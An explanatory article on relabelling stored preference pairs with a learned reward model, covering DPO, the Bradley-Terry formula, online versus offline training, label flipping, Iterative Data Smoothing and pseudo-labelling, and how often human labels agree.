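# Relabelling preference data with a learned reward model, and whether it recovers the benefit of online training

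## Preference pairs and the two things that online training changes

Preference tuning trains a language model on comparisons between responses. It follows pretraining, where the model learns to predict text, and supervised fine-tuning (SFT), where it learns to imitate good answers. Each comparison is a preference pair, which consists of a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The best-known approach, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was first developed with pairs that people had judged. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that SFT pushes the model towards one given text, token by token, while preference methods work on whole responses and also show the model what to avoid.

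Some developers collect their pairs once and train on that fixed set. Others use what researchers usually call online training, in which the model writes new responses as it trains and a second model judges them. Online training tends to give better results, but it takes more computation because the model has to keep generating text. It also changes both the responses and the judgements. Relabelling changes only the judgements. It keeps the old responses and replaces each recorded choice with the one implied by a reward model, a network trained to predict which response people would prefer. If relabelling recovered most of the benefit of online training, developers could skip much of the generation.

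### From prompt to update

*Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (Xiong, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reproduces a pair from HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic. A user asks how to get a girlfriend to cook more. The assistant suggests reminding her how nice the food tastes, and the user answers that they could do that more. That exchange is the prompt, x. The chosen response agrees and adds that the user could tell her how much they appreciate the work, including finding the ingredients and cleaning the kitchen. The rejected response only asks whether the user has thought of making their interactions more harmonious. A person compared the two responses once and picked the first, and the dataset has kept that label since.

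The policy, π, is the model being trained. Given a prompt x, it assigns each possible response y a probability π(y|x), which is the product of the probabilities of the response's successive tokens (words or pieces of words). The reference policy, π_ref, is a frozen model, usually the SFT model from which the policy starts, in which case the two are identical at the first step of training.

The policy drifts away from the reference model during training, and the KL divergence measures how far. It is the average of the logarithm of π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over responses sampled from the policy, and it is zero when the two models agree. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for keeping it small: a reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it learned from, and an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

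In classical RLHF the cooking pair goes first to the reward model. Developers often build this from the SFT model by adding a layer that outputs a single number, the score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952, links scores to choices:

P(A beats B | x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. A score difference of 0 gives 0.5, a difference of 1 gives about 0.73, and a difference of 3 gives about 0.95. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the probability, so a score means little unless it is compared with another score for the same prompt. To train the reward model, developers minimise −log σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ) over the dataset, where y⁺ is the chosen response and y⁻ is the rejected one. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then has the policy generate responses and adjusts it to maximise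 their average score minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy.

Rafailov and colleagues found a way to skip both the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning. The policy that maximises score minus β times KL has a known form: its probability for a response is proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y)/β ). Solving that equation for the score gives

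r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

where Z(x) is a normalising constant that depends on the prompt alone. Z(x) is very expensive to compute, but the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another for the same prompt, so the constant cancels. What remains expresses the probability of a human choice through the policy itself. Fitting it to the recorded choices gives the loss for direct preference optimization (DPO):

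L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Each logarithm is positive if the policy now gives that response more probability than the reference policy does, and negative if it gives less. Training averages the loss over all the pairs. A typical β is 0.1, the value Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used for DPO in *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback*.

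Some invented numbers for the cooking pair illustrate the loss. At the first step both logarithms are zero, so σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose that later the policy has made the chosen response about seven times as likely as it was (a change of +2 in the logarithm) and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely (−3). The bracket is then 5, which β scales to 0.5, and the loss falls to 0.47. The next update pushes the probabilities in the same directions, but its weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.38 because the policy already puts the two responses in the right order. Pairs in the wrong order get the largest weights. The loss depends only on the gap between the two logarithms, though, and Lambert notes that in practice both probabilities often fall, with that of the rejected response falling further.

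Swapping the two labels without changing the responses reverses the sign of the bracketed term. The loss rises to 0.97, and the update pushes in the opposite direction with a weight of 0.62. The text of a pair determines which responses the update acts on, and the label determines which one it makes more likely.

### Text and label as separate ingredients

Each pair therefore has two histories: who wrote the responses and when, and who assigned the label and when.

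The first thing that online training changes is the text of the responses. In the recipe of Rafailov and colleagues, the reference policy writes both responses and people then judge them. This stored text starts on-policy, meaning that it is what the policy itself would write at the first step of training. Most developers would rather reuse a public dataset, where the responses often come from other models. In that case, Rafailov and colleagues advise first fine-tuning the reference policy on the chosen responses to narrow the gap. Guo and colleagues distinguish two mismatches between the policy and the dataset. One is present from the start if a different model wrote the dataset. The other grows during training as the policy moves away from its starting point, and no choice of dataset prevents it. Fresh text, which the current policy or a recent version of it writes during training, avoids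 the first mismatch and keeps the second small.

Labels come from equally varied sources. The original label on a stored pair is the one that came with the dataset. It may come from a person, as in the cooking example, but Lambert reports that most of the popular datasets for DPO-like methods now use labels from a strong language model. For the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, the developers took the chosen responses from a large model and the rejected ones from a small model of the same family, so the label depends only on which model wrote the response. A reward-model label is added later, by scoring both responses and either marking the higher-scoring one as chosen or keeping the Bradley-Terry probability as a softer label.

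Crossing the two ingredients gives four combinations.

| | Original label | Reward-model label |
|---|---|---|
| Stored text | Ordinary DPO on a fixed dataset | Relabelling: the old responses, judged again |
| Fresh text | Empty: a new response has no old label | The reinforcement-learning step of RLHF; DPO on newly sampled pairs |

The empty cell exists because two responses that the policy has just written have no old label to keep. Usually a reward model labels them, though Guo and colleagues instead prompt a large language model to choose the better response. People can also do the labelling in rounds, since asking them at every training step would cost far too much. Xiong and colleagues describe how the makers of Claude and Llama 2 put newly trained models in front of crowdworkers about once a week and collected their choices.

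Moving from ordinary DPO to online training changes both the source of the responses and the source of the labels. In the experiments of Guo and colleagues, the offline runs used stored responses with human labels, while the online runs used fresh responses labelled by Google's PaLM 2 model. Human evaluators preferred the online versions, with an average win rate of about 66%, but this result doesn't separate the effect of the fresh responses from the effect of the new labeller. Guo and colleagues do distinguish the two changes in their comparison of six methods, which has one column for "on-policy generation" and another for "online feedback". But every method they list has either both properties or neither, so the comparison leaves out relabelled stored responses, which would have only one.

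### Two senses of "online"

This literature is hard to read partly because "online" has two meanings, and the same training run can be online under one and offline under the other.

Xiong and colleagues call training online if it can ask people for new judgements along the way, and offline if it cannot. They therefore class several methods as offline even though all the text is newly generated, because a learned reward model labels it instead of a person. These methods include reinforcement learning against a fixed reward model and RAFT, which generates several responses to each prompt and fine-tunes on the ones that score highest. *RLHF Workflow* (2024) follows the same convention, defining offline learning by the inability to consult the source of preferences again during training. Work on exploration, the problem of deciding which new responses are worth asking a person to judge, also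 follows it. In *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), each round of online training fits a reward model to human choices, updates the policy against it, and then samples new pairs for human evaluators to label. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) also bases its definition on querying new feedback.

The other convention classifies training as online or offline by where the responses come from. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the same loss function for both kinds of run. The offline algorithm took its responses from a fixed dataset, while the online algorithm sampled them from the current policy. Neither run used new human labels. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) makes the same distinction, and a recent survey,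 *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), describes online preference optimization as still supervised by preferences, but with data closer to what the current policy produces.

Guo and colleagues fit neither convention exactly, because they use "on-policy" to describe the text and "online" to describe the feedback. Text is on-policy if it is sampled from the current policy, and feedback is online if the annotator gives it as soon as the text is sampled. Such feedback counts as online even if it comes from a machine, while feedback gathered in advance is offline even if the text happens to suit the policy. The survey by Winata, Zhao and colleagues (2024), *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks*, also makes two distinctions. It sorts methods into online and offline, then calls an online method on-policy if the policy that generates the data is the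 one being optimised.

Confusing the conventions leads to mistakes. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, compares several training schemes. Its "offline RLHF" collects all its choices on responses from the initial model, fits a reward model to them, and then trains the policy on pairs freshly sampled from the policy itself. Tang and colleagues would call that online. The paper's "online" scheme also gathers new choices and updates the reward model after every batch of 64 prompts. The full algorithm, which also looks for pairs on which its reward model is uncertain, needed fewer than 20,000 choices to match offline RLHF with 200,000, with a large reward model standing in for the human raters. This result shows how to use a labelling budget more efficiently, but it doesn't measure the value of fresh text over stored text, because the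 policy trains on fresh text in both schemes. The paper cites Tang and colleagues for the advantage of online over offline methods, but in their work "offline" means training on stored text.

From here on, "online" means that the policy, or a recent version of it, writes the responses during training, and that they are also labelled during training, normally by a reward model. It does not imply new human labels, which are mentioned where they were used. "Offline" means stored text with its original labels. Relabelled stored text is named separately because it combines the stored text of offline training with the new labels of online training. Lambert uses "relabelling" more loosely, applying it to D2PO, which uses a reward model to create new preference data during training. Here, relabelling always starts from a pair that already had a label.

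### The question in testable form

It is not obvious why online training should help when people provide no new preference labels. Tang and colleagues point out that in most reinforcement learning the online learner receives the true reward, so it naturally does better than one limited to existing data. An online language model receives only a reward model's scores, and in their experiments the reward model was trained on the same pairs as the offline algorithm, so both methods had the same human information. If online training still does better, either the reward model puts that information into a more useful form, in which case its labels should also help on old text, or training on new text itself helps.

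Three training runs can tell these apart. All start from the same policy and use the same prompts and the same loss. One trains on stored text with the original labels, another on the same stored text with reward-model labels, and the last on fresh text with labels from that same reward model. The reward model must have learned only from the original pairs; otherwise an apparent benefit of relabelling could be a benefit of extra human data. A judge other than the reward model then measures quality, Q, as a win rate against a fixed opponent. The comparison should also hold the KL divergence equal, since, as Tang and colleagues argue, distance from the reference policy works like a budget, and a run that has spent more of it is not directly comparable with one that has spent less. The share of the online advantage that relabelling recovers is

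(Q_relabelled − Q_offline) / (Q_online − Q_offline)

The share measures how much of the online advantage appears when the text stays fixed and only the labels are renewed. With invented win rates of 50% offline, 54% after relabelling and 60% online, the share is 0.4. It would be close to 1 if nearly all of the advantage came from the new labels, and close to 0 if nearly all of it came from the fresh text. It could be negative if the reward model's labels were worse than the ones they replaced. Because one cell of the table is empty, no experiment can introduce the fresh text first and the new labels afterwards, so the share always describes the effect of new labels on old text.

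## How a reward model relabels stored pairs

Relabelling takes four steps:

1. Train a reward model on the pairs with their original labels.
2. Score both responses in every pair with that reward model.
3. Convert each score difference into a label.
4. Train on the same pairs with the new labels.

The procedure generates no text. The reward model scores each response in one pass, and if the model stays fixed, a developer has to score each response only once.

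The last step can train the policy, which gives the relabelled run in the three-way comparison above. In much of the published work, it
trains a reward model instead, and a policy then trains against that reward model on fresh text. These experiments show how relabelling behaves, but they don't measure how much of the online advantage it recovers.

In the second step, the reward model's labels often differ from the ones it was trained on. If it had memorised the dataset, relabelling would change nothing. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, the dataset that contains the cooking example. On about a quarter of the training pairs, the ten models on average gave the rejected response the higher score.

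### From a score difference to a label

Suppose a person chose response B, but the reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.5. The label q is the probability that A is better, so the person's choice gives q = 0. Hard relabelling sets q = 1 because A has the higher score. Soft relabelling applies the Bradley-Terry formula to the score difference of 0.7, which gives q = σ(0.7) = 0.668.

DPO accepts either kind of label if the loss has a term for each outcome:

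L = −q log σ(z) − (1 − q) log σ(−z)

Here z is β times the bracket in the DPO loss, with A as the chosen response and B as the rejected one. The derivative of L with respect to z is σ(z) − q, so each update moves σ(z), the policy's probability that A is better, towards q. At the first step of training σ(z) is 0.5, so the original label pushes the policy towards B with strength 0.5, the hard label pushes it equally strongly towards A, and the soft label pushes it towards A about a third as strongly.

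The two kinds of label also have different end points. With q = 1 the loss keeps falling as z grows, however large z already is. With q = 0.668 it is lowest at z = 0.7, where the policy's gap between the responses equals the reward model's. (Some methods train the policy on the score difference directly, and a later section covers them.)

Other rules add a condition or a gradual step. Applied to the same pair, they give quite different results:

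| Rule | Label q for A | First update |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the person's choice | 0 | Towards B, strength 0.50 |
| Hard relabelling | 1 | Towards A, strength 0.50 |
| Soft relabelling | 0.668 | Towards A, strength 0.17 |
| Mix 30% of the model's probability into the old label | 0.20 | Towards B, strength 0.30 |
| Flip only the pairs that contradict the model most | 0 or 1, depending on the cutoff | Towards B or A, strength 0.50 |
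| Keep only pairs on which the model is at least 80% confident | None, as the pair drops out | None |

Wang and colleagues tracked a reward model through a long training run and found that most of its preference probabilities ended up close to 0 or 1. Soft labels from such a model are nearly the same as hard labels, so they add little information.

### Flipping only some of the labels

A reward model also makes mistakes, and relabelling every pair where it disagrees with the person would copy all of those mistakes into the dataset. Wang and colleagues therefore took the size of the disagreement into account. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected response's score from the chosen one's and averaged this gap over ten reward models trained on the same data in different random orders. A large positive average means the models score the chosen response well above the rejected one, an average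 near zero means they score the two about equally, and a clearly negative average means they score the rejected response higher.

Two examples from HH-RLHF illustrate what the gap measures. In one, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and both responses ask what kind the user has in mind. The average gap is 0.0027. In the other, a user asks how to study efficiently for a test. The recorded choice is "That's a tough one", the rejected response is a paragraph of sensible advice, and the gap is −5.86.

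To check the measure, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation set and sorted the pairs by gap into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label on 95.6% of the pairs in the top group, 54.4% where the gap was near zero, and 16.4% in the bottom group. They also split the training set into tenths by gap and trained a new reward model on each. On the validation set, the models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing, and those trained on the next two did about as well as guessing. After they flipped the labels in the two lowest tenths, the same pairs produced useful reward models.

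The "weakest 20%" of pairs that this method flips are those where the models' scores most strongly contradict the label, not those where the scores are nearly equal. Flipping pairs with a gap near zero would do little, because either label is about equally likely to be right.

Whether flipping improved the reward model trained on the full dataset depends on which validation labels are used. On the original labels, the ordinary reward model scored higher than the ones trained on corrected data, peaking at around 4,500 steps. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, because the validation labels contain the same kind of noise as the training labels. On validation pairs labelled by GPT-4, and on those where GPT-4 and the original label agreed, the models trained on corrected data were steadier and better overall. One of these models was trained on labels that were softened instead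 of flipped, by the same fixed amount for every pair with a negative gap, regardless of the gap's size.

They then trained policies by reinforcement learning against these reward models, without any KL penalty. With the ordinary reward model, the KL divergence rose sharply and fluctuated late in training, whereas with the corrected ones it rose steadily. GPT-4 judged the policies trained with the corrected models clearly better on prompts that try to elicit harmful answers and only slightly better on ordinary requests for help. Since these policies trained on newly generated text, the result is evidence for using the corrected reward models, not for training a policy on flipped pairs.

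Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested flipped pairs on the policy itself. They trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on four datasets and flipped or removed the pairs with the lowest gaps, averaging over eight reward models trained on the dataset in question. For each dataset they reported the best result from treating 10, 20, 30 or 40% of the pairs. A separate reward model, which had played no part in the cleaning, scored the policies' answers:

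| Dataset | Original labels | Lowest gaps flipped | Lowest gaps removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.001 | 5.248 | 6.333 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.109 | 4.114 | 3.889 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.318 | 6.125 | 6.482 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.509 | 5.207 | 6.534 |

Flipping lowered the score on three datasets and left it about the same on the fourth. Flipping did better when GPT-4o compared answers directly. On every dataset except HelpSteer2, policies trained on flipped pairs won or tied at least 52% of comparisons with those trained on uncleaned pairs, but this is weak evidence of improvement because the rate counts ties as successes.

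Yeh and Li looked for the reason in a sample of 50 HelpSteer2 pairs flagged by a different detector, a majority vote of six publicly available reward models. Many had poor prompts: a bare greeting, a vague question, or a request for product descriptions that gave no product data. Both responses to such a prompt tend to be generic or invented, so neither order of the two teaches the policy much. Some of the flagged labels were also right, and flipping made them wrong. Removing a pair avoids both problems. On PKU-SafeRLHF, removing the pairs that the committee flagged raised the score to 8.478, while flipping the same pairs cut it to 3.179. On Anthropic-HH, however, flipping by committee raised the score from 6.001 to 7.010, so flipping is not always harmful. (A committee of public reward models also brings in whatever outside preference data its members learned from, which makes it unsuitable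 for measuring what relabelling alone achieves.)

A reward model can also select which labels to recheck and leave the relabelling to a better judge. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did this in *Skywork-Reward-V2* with 40 million pairs, of which they kept 26 million. In the early rounds, people checked a small set of pairs under a strict protocol. For each of these pairs that the reward model got wrong, the pipeline retrieved up to eight similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It retrieved fewer when the model was right and confident. A group of language models then relabelled the retrieved pairs, with human-labelled examples in the prompt. In the later, automatic stage, pairs skipped relabelling if the reward model was confident in the recorded label, so tens of millions of them did not have to be annotated again.

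### When refreshing the labels changes anything

Online training keeps producing new labels because it keeps producing new text. Relabelling stored pairs every few hundred steps with a frozen reward model returns the same labels each time. The score r(x, y) depends on the prompt, the response and the reward model's weights, and none of these change for a stored pair. The policy's weights do not enter the calculation, so even a large improvement in the policy has no effect on the labels.

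Label refresh has an effect only if someone retrains the reward model between passes. Retraining on the same pairs in a different order changes some labels, but mostly by chance. Retraining on new human labels adds new information, which a later section covers. The remaining option, which needs no new human input, is to retrain the reward model on labels it has revised.

The policy's progress affects the labels only when the policy assigns them itself. This is possible in DPO because the policy is also an implicit reward model, and the labels then change with every update. But the policy learns nothing new from a stored pair if its own label is the only signal. If q always equals σ(z), the derivative σ(z) − q is zero and the pair has no effect. If the policy gives the pair a hard label instead, the update only widens the existing gap. Self-labelling methods therefore need something else to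 learn from, such as human-labelled pairs kept in the training data. SPA, one such method, changes the text as well as the labels, because the current policy writes new responses and labels them with its implicit reward.

Even when a label depends on the current model, refreshing it may not be worth the extra computation. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) describes training a model to predict its own behaviour, so the correct answers can change during training. Recomputing the answers for 100 or 1,000 stored examples every 30, 62 or 125 steps added 25 to 60% to the running time and did not improve quality. After about 250 steps, the model's behaviour had drifted too little for the new answers to differ much from the old. The run was short and did not use preference pairs, so the result is only weak evidence about longer preference training.

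The practice of relabelling after every reward-model update comes from robot control. In *PEBBLE*, Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) trained simulated robots to walk and handle objects using comparisons between short clips of their behaviour. A reward model trained on these comparisons scored every moment of behaviour. The robot's controller stored its past experience with those scores in a memory called a replay buffer, and learned from it repeatedly.

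The reward model kept changing as new comparisons came in, so older experience carried scores from earlier versions of the model, and the controller was learning from several inconsistent reward functions at once. Earlier methods had avoided this problem by learning only from the newest behaviour, which wastes most of the experience and so requires more human comparisons. Lee and colleagues instead rescored the whole buffer each time they updated the reward model. In a test with a four-legged robot and 1,400 comparisons, the method learned markedly better with rescoring than without it. *Balancing Multiple Objectives in Urban Traffic Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the same schedule to traffic signals, with a language model supplying the comparisons.

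PEBBLE differs from relabelling a preference dataset in three ways that favour PEBBLE. It replaces scores on single moments and leaves the original comparisons unchanged. Each new reward model has learned from fresh comparisons, which in most of the experiments came from a program that knew the true reward. The buffer holds the robot's own behaviour, and the current policy keeps adding to it. The reason for rescoring, to keep all of the training data consistent with one reward model, does carry over to language models, but a dataset relabelled once by a frozen reward model already has that consistency.

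### Iterative Data Smoothing

In *Iterative Data Smoothing*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) worked out what happens when a reward model repeatedly revises its own training labels. They wanted to fix two known problems. The first is that a reward model's predictions on unseen pairs often get worse after one epoch (one pass through the dataset). The second is overoptimization, where a policy trains too hard against a reward model and the model's score keeps rising while true quality falls.

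They traced both to comparisons that the data barely cover. They illustrate this with a bandit problem, which has no prompts and only a few fixed options. Option 1 has a true reward of 1, and options 2 and 3 have a true reward of 0. The dataset compares options 1 and 2 a thousand times but options 1 and 3 only once. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, option 3 wins that single comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, the reward model's only evidence about option 3 is that it beat option 1. Widening the gap between their scores always lowers the usual loss a little further, so the score of option 3 rises without limit as training continues. A policy that maximises the score then picks option 3, despite its true reward of 0.

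Iterative Data Smoothing adds one line to ordinary reward-model training. Every label starts at its recorded value, 0 or 1, and each round consists of two updates:

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

q ← (1 − w) q + w σ( r(A) − r(B) )

The first line is an ordinary training step on the current labels, where θ stands for the reward model's weights and α for the learning rate. The second moves each label part of the way towards the probability that the updated model predicts. The mixing weight w sets how far. (Zhu and colleagues call it β, which here already stands for the strength of the KL penalty.)

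Take the pair from before, where the person chose B and the reward model gives A a probability of 0.668. With a mixing weight of 0.3, and the scores held fixed for simplicity, the label for A goes

0 → 0.20 → 0.34 → 0.44 → 0.51

The label crosses one half at the fourth update, and from then on the pair counts in favour of A. After t updates the label is 0.668 × (1 − 0.7ᵗ), which approaches 0.668. The more strongly the reward model favours A over the person's choice of B, the sooner the label flips. At a probability of 0.95 it flips at the third update, and at 0.55 only at the seventh. If the probability were below one half, it would never flip. In the real algorithm the scores change too. The reward model trains on the old label while the label is still changing, which raises B's score and delays or prevents the flip.

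The benefit comes from the relative speed of the two updates. In the bandit problem, the gap between two options changes at a rate proportional to how often the dataset compares them, while the label changes at rate w however often they are compared. When the comparison is frequent, the gap changes much faster than the label. It settles at the value that fits the observed choices before the labels have changed noticeably, and the reward model learns the right preference.

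For a rare comparison, the label changes faster than the gap between the scores. Both scores start out equal, so the predicted probability starts at 0.5 and the label moves towards 0.5 before the gap can grow much. With invented rates of 0.01 for the gap and 0.3 for the label, a recorded label of 1 falls to 0.85, then to 0.75, and to 0.51 after ten updates. By then the label barely affects the scores, and the gap levels off at about 0.017, which corresponds to a probability of 0.504. Rare comparisons therefore change the rewards least, even though their labels change most. Option 3's single lucky win no longer sends its score to infinity.

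The same analysis explains why developers get good results by stopping after one epoch. If all the scores start equal, one gradient step on the full dataset gives each option a score proportional to its wins minus its losses, so the score of an option compared only once can't move far. Smoothing is meant to preserve this limit on rarely compared options while allowing enough training to estimate the common comparisons properly.

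The algorithm also works only if it stops in time. Zhu and colleagues proved that if it runs to convergence, every score ends up equal and every label ends up at one half, so the reward model loses all of its information. The result is useful only after the score gaps on common pairs have settled and before their labels start drifting toward one half. A second version of the algorithm, which leaves the labels unchanged and gives less weight to uncertain pairs, does converge to a correct result, but in preliminary tests it worked less well and still overfitted.

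Zhu and colleagues simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 options, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a mixing weight of 0.001. Ordinary training overfitted, and so did a variant that subtracts a penalty from the scores of rarely compared options. With smoothing, the loss on the true preferences fell and then levelled off, and the policy reached the best option even when it could move far from its starting point. They ran the policy test with a single random seed, so it only illustrates the theory.

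For the language-model experiments, Zhu and colleagues labelled pairs of HH-RLHF responses with a 6-billion-parameter gold reward model, then trained proxy reward models of 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on those labels. Ordinary training began to overfit after one or two epochs, while the loss with smoothing continued to fall. They then took the best checkpoint from each method and used reinforcement learning to train a 125-million-parameter policy against it. The gold score began to fall after a few thousand steps with the ordinary reward model but kept rising with the smoothed one. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, the two reward models differed little in accuracy, but the policies trained against them still differed clearly.

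These runs do not match the theory closely. The mixing weight was 0.7, and at that weight the label in the worked example would cross one half at the second update. Zhu and colleagues also found it helpful to return to the best checkpoint at the end of every epoch, because a bad round of labels could damage the model. In a text dataset, practically every pair of responses occurs only once, so "rare" has to mean that few other pairs resemble it, which is harder to define precisely than a count.

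### Confidence thresholds and pseudo-labels

Smoothing revises every label a little. Another approach keeps the human labels and has the reward model label unlabelled pairs, but only those on which it is confident. Researchers call these pseudo-labels. Strictly, this is labelling rather than relabelling, but the steps are the same and the schedule is the most fully tested of any discussed here.

In *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) took about 700,000 labelled pairs from a mixture of public datasets and hid most of the labels. Their method, SSRM, first trains a reward model on the pairs that keep their labels, then uses it to score the rest. Each pair on which the model gives one response a probability of at least 0.8 gets a hard label and joins the training set. The pair with a probability of 0.668 would not meet this threshold.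 After another round of training, the process starts again from the human-labelled pairs alone, so a pseudo-label from one round can change or disappear in the next.

The threshold is essential. He and colleagues point out that a reward model trained on all of its own labels would not improve, because every label would repeat what it already predicts. Confident labels are more often right, and training on them can improve the model's judgement of pairs it was unsure about.

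A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters, trained on one sixteenth of the labels, scored 68.8% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better response. Three rounds of SSRM raised this to 84.2%, compared with 86.2% for a model trained on all the original labels. A smaller Gemma model, which started with a quarter of the labels, improved from 52.4% to 62.5%, compared with 65.8% when trained on all of them. Self-training closed about 88% of the gap to full-label training for the larger model and 76% for the smaller one. Most of the improvement came in the first two rounds. In the third, the Gemma model added no more pairs than in the second and barely improved.

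He and colleagues also used the Gemma reward model to label stored pairs for DPO, once before self-training and once after it. The policy scored 1.41 on MT-Bench, a conversation test graded by GPT-4, before any preference training. It scored 1.76 when trained on the earlier labels and 2.29 when trained on the later ones. The text was the same in both runs, so the improvement came from the better labels. However, the comparison doesn't include a run with the original labels or one with fresh text. Self-training also depends on a reasonably accurate first reward model, because a weak one can assign wrong labels with high confidence, and later models then learn from those errors.

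*PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) applies pseudo-labels to reward models for individual users. It labels single responses instead of pairs, which is a problem because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on score differences within a pair, so scores from different pairs may not be comparable. A reward model can score one pair at 101 and 100 and another at 1 and 0 and still rank both correctly. A threshold between 1 and 100 would then label both responses in the first pair good and both in the second bad.

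Xu and colleagues therefore added a penalty that pulls the average score of each labelled pair towards zero. For each user, they fitted a curve that converts a response's score into the probability that it is a chosen response. Responses with a probability above a threshold t, set between 0.6 and 0.9 depending on the dataset, counted as good for that user. Those below 1 − t counted as bad, and the rest stayed unlabelled. At the end of each round, they used the current model to replace all the pseudo-labels and trained a new model from random weights.

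Without the penalty, the pseudo-labels lowered accuracy for users seen in training by 2.9 to 6.5 percentage points; with it, they raised accuracy by 0.5 to 1.8 points. When Xu and colleagues deliberately corrupted a fifth of the human labels, the pseudo-labels added 3.2 points if the unlabelled responses came from the same language models as the labelled ones, but only 0.7 if they came from different models.

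## How reward-model labels differ from labels people gave once

A one-time human label records one choice by one person, who may have misread the prompt, clicked the wrong button or had unusual taste. A reward model's label is based on thousands of such choices, so a single mistake matters much less. But the reward model also makes errors, and it repeats them on every pair with the same features. Relabelling replaces the human errors with the model's, so its value depends on how many errors each set of labels contains and which pairs they affect.

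### How often people agree

Most requests have no answer key, so researchers judge the quality of human labels by how often people agree. Wang and colleagues cite 2022 figures showing that Anthropic's researchers agreed with their HH-RLHF crowd workers on about 63% of comparisons, and OpenAI's training labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of theirs. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) had 50 people judge HH-RLHF pairs again, and their choices matched the recorded labels only 56.1% of the time.

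Two people disagree whenever exactly one of them makes a mistake, so the agreement rate is lower than the accuracy of either. If each picks the better response with probability a, independently of the other, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)²

If two people agree on 63% of pairs, each labels about 75.5% of them correctly, so roughly a quarter of the labels are wrong. If they agree on 72.6%, about 16% of the labels are wrong. These estimates are rough because they assume that both people are equally careful, that their mistakes are unrelated and that every pair has one correct answer.

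Often a pair of responses has no single correct preference label. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which several people judged each pair. Annotators took opposite sides on overall preference for 45.6% of the pairs, but agreed fully on harmlessness for 87.1%. Some apparent noise is therefore real disagreement, and relabelling cannot produce one label that is right for people on both sides.

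Careful collection makes human labels more consistent. For NVIDIA's dataset, described in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators rated each pair. The developers kept the three ratings closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those were more than two steps apart. Agreement reached a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Part of that agreement is due to the filtering, which removed the worst disagreements before the calculation.

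Asking annotators to explain their choices may not catch mistakes. Wu's participants chose a response and then justified the choice on a separate page. In a fifth of the trials, that page showed the rejected response as their choice. Participants missed 91% of the 200 swaps, and some praised details found only in the rejected response.

### Random errors cancel, but biases spread

Pooling judgements reduces random error. If each person is wrong 25% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong about 16% of the time and a majority of five about 10%. Most datasets have only one vote per pair, but a reward model gets a similar benefit by pooling votes across pairs that resemble each other. If a hundred pairs compare a direct answer with an evasive one, a few wrong labels hardly change the model's scores.

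Suppose people prefer response A with probability p, and a fraction f of the labels then flip at random. The recorded label favours A with probability (1 − f)p + f(1 − p). With p = 0.9 and f = 0.3, this is 0.66. A reward model that fits these labels perfectly still ranks A first, but the score difference between the responses shrinks from 2.2 to 0.7. Hard labels from this model would not change, but soft labels would favour A much less strongly.

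Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, flipped 30% of the labels in four datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters. The models kept 79% to 95% of their peak accuracy, and their predicted probabilities moved towards 0.5. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), which used graded labels, replacing half of the training labels with random ones lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 84.3% to 75.7%.

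A model can also match a group's judgement better than an individual does. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56% of the time, while a language model matched the majority on 72% of pairs. This comparison favours the model, because a majority vote is less noisy than one person's choice. A fairer test left out one person at a time and compared both that person and the model with the remaining annotators. In 84.1% of these comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining annotators at least as often as the person did.

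Pooling can't remove an error that most labels share. Suppose that people pick the longer of two equally good responses 60% of the time, and a reward model learns this exactly. Soft relabelling gives the longer response a label of 0.6, so the bias keeps its original size. Hard relabelling marks the longer response as chosen every time, because it always has the higher score. A modest bias in the human labels becomes a fixed rule in the new ones. (Fisch and colleagues, whose experiment the next section describes, planted a length bias on purpose.)

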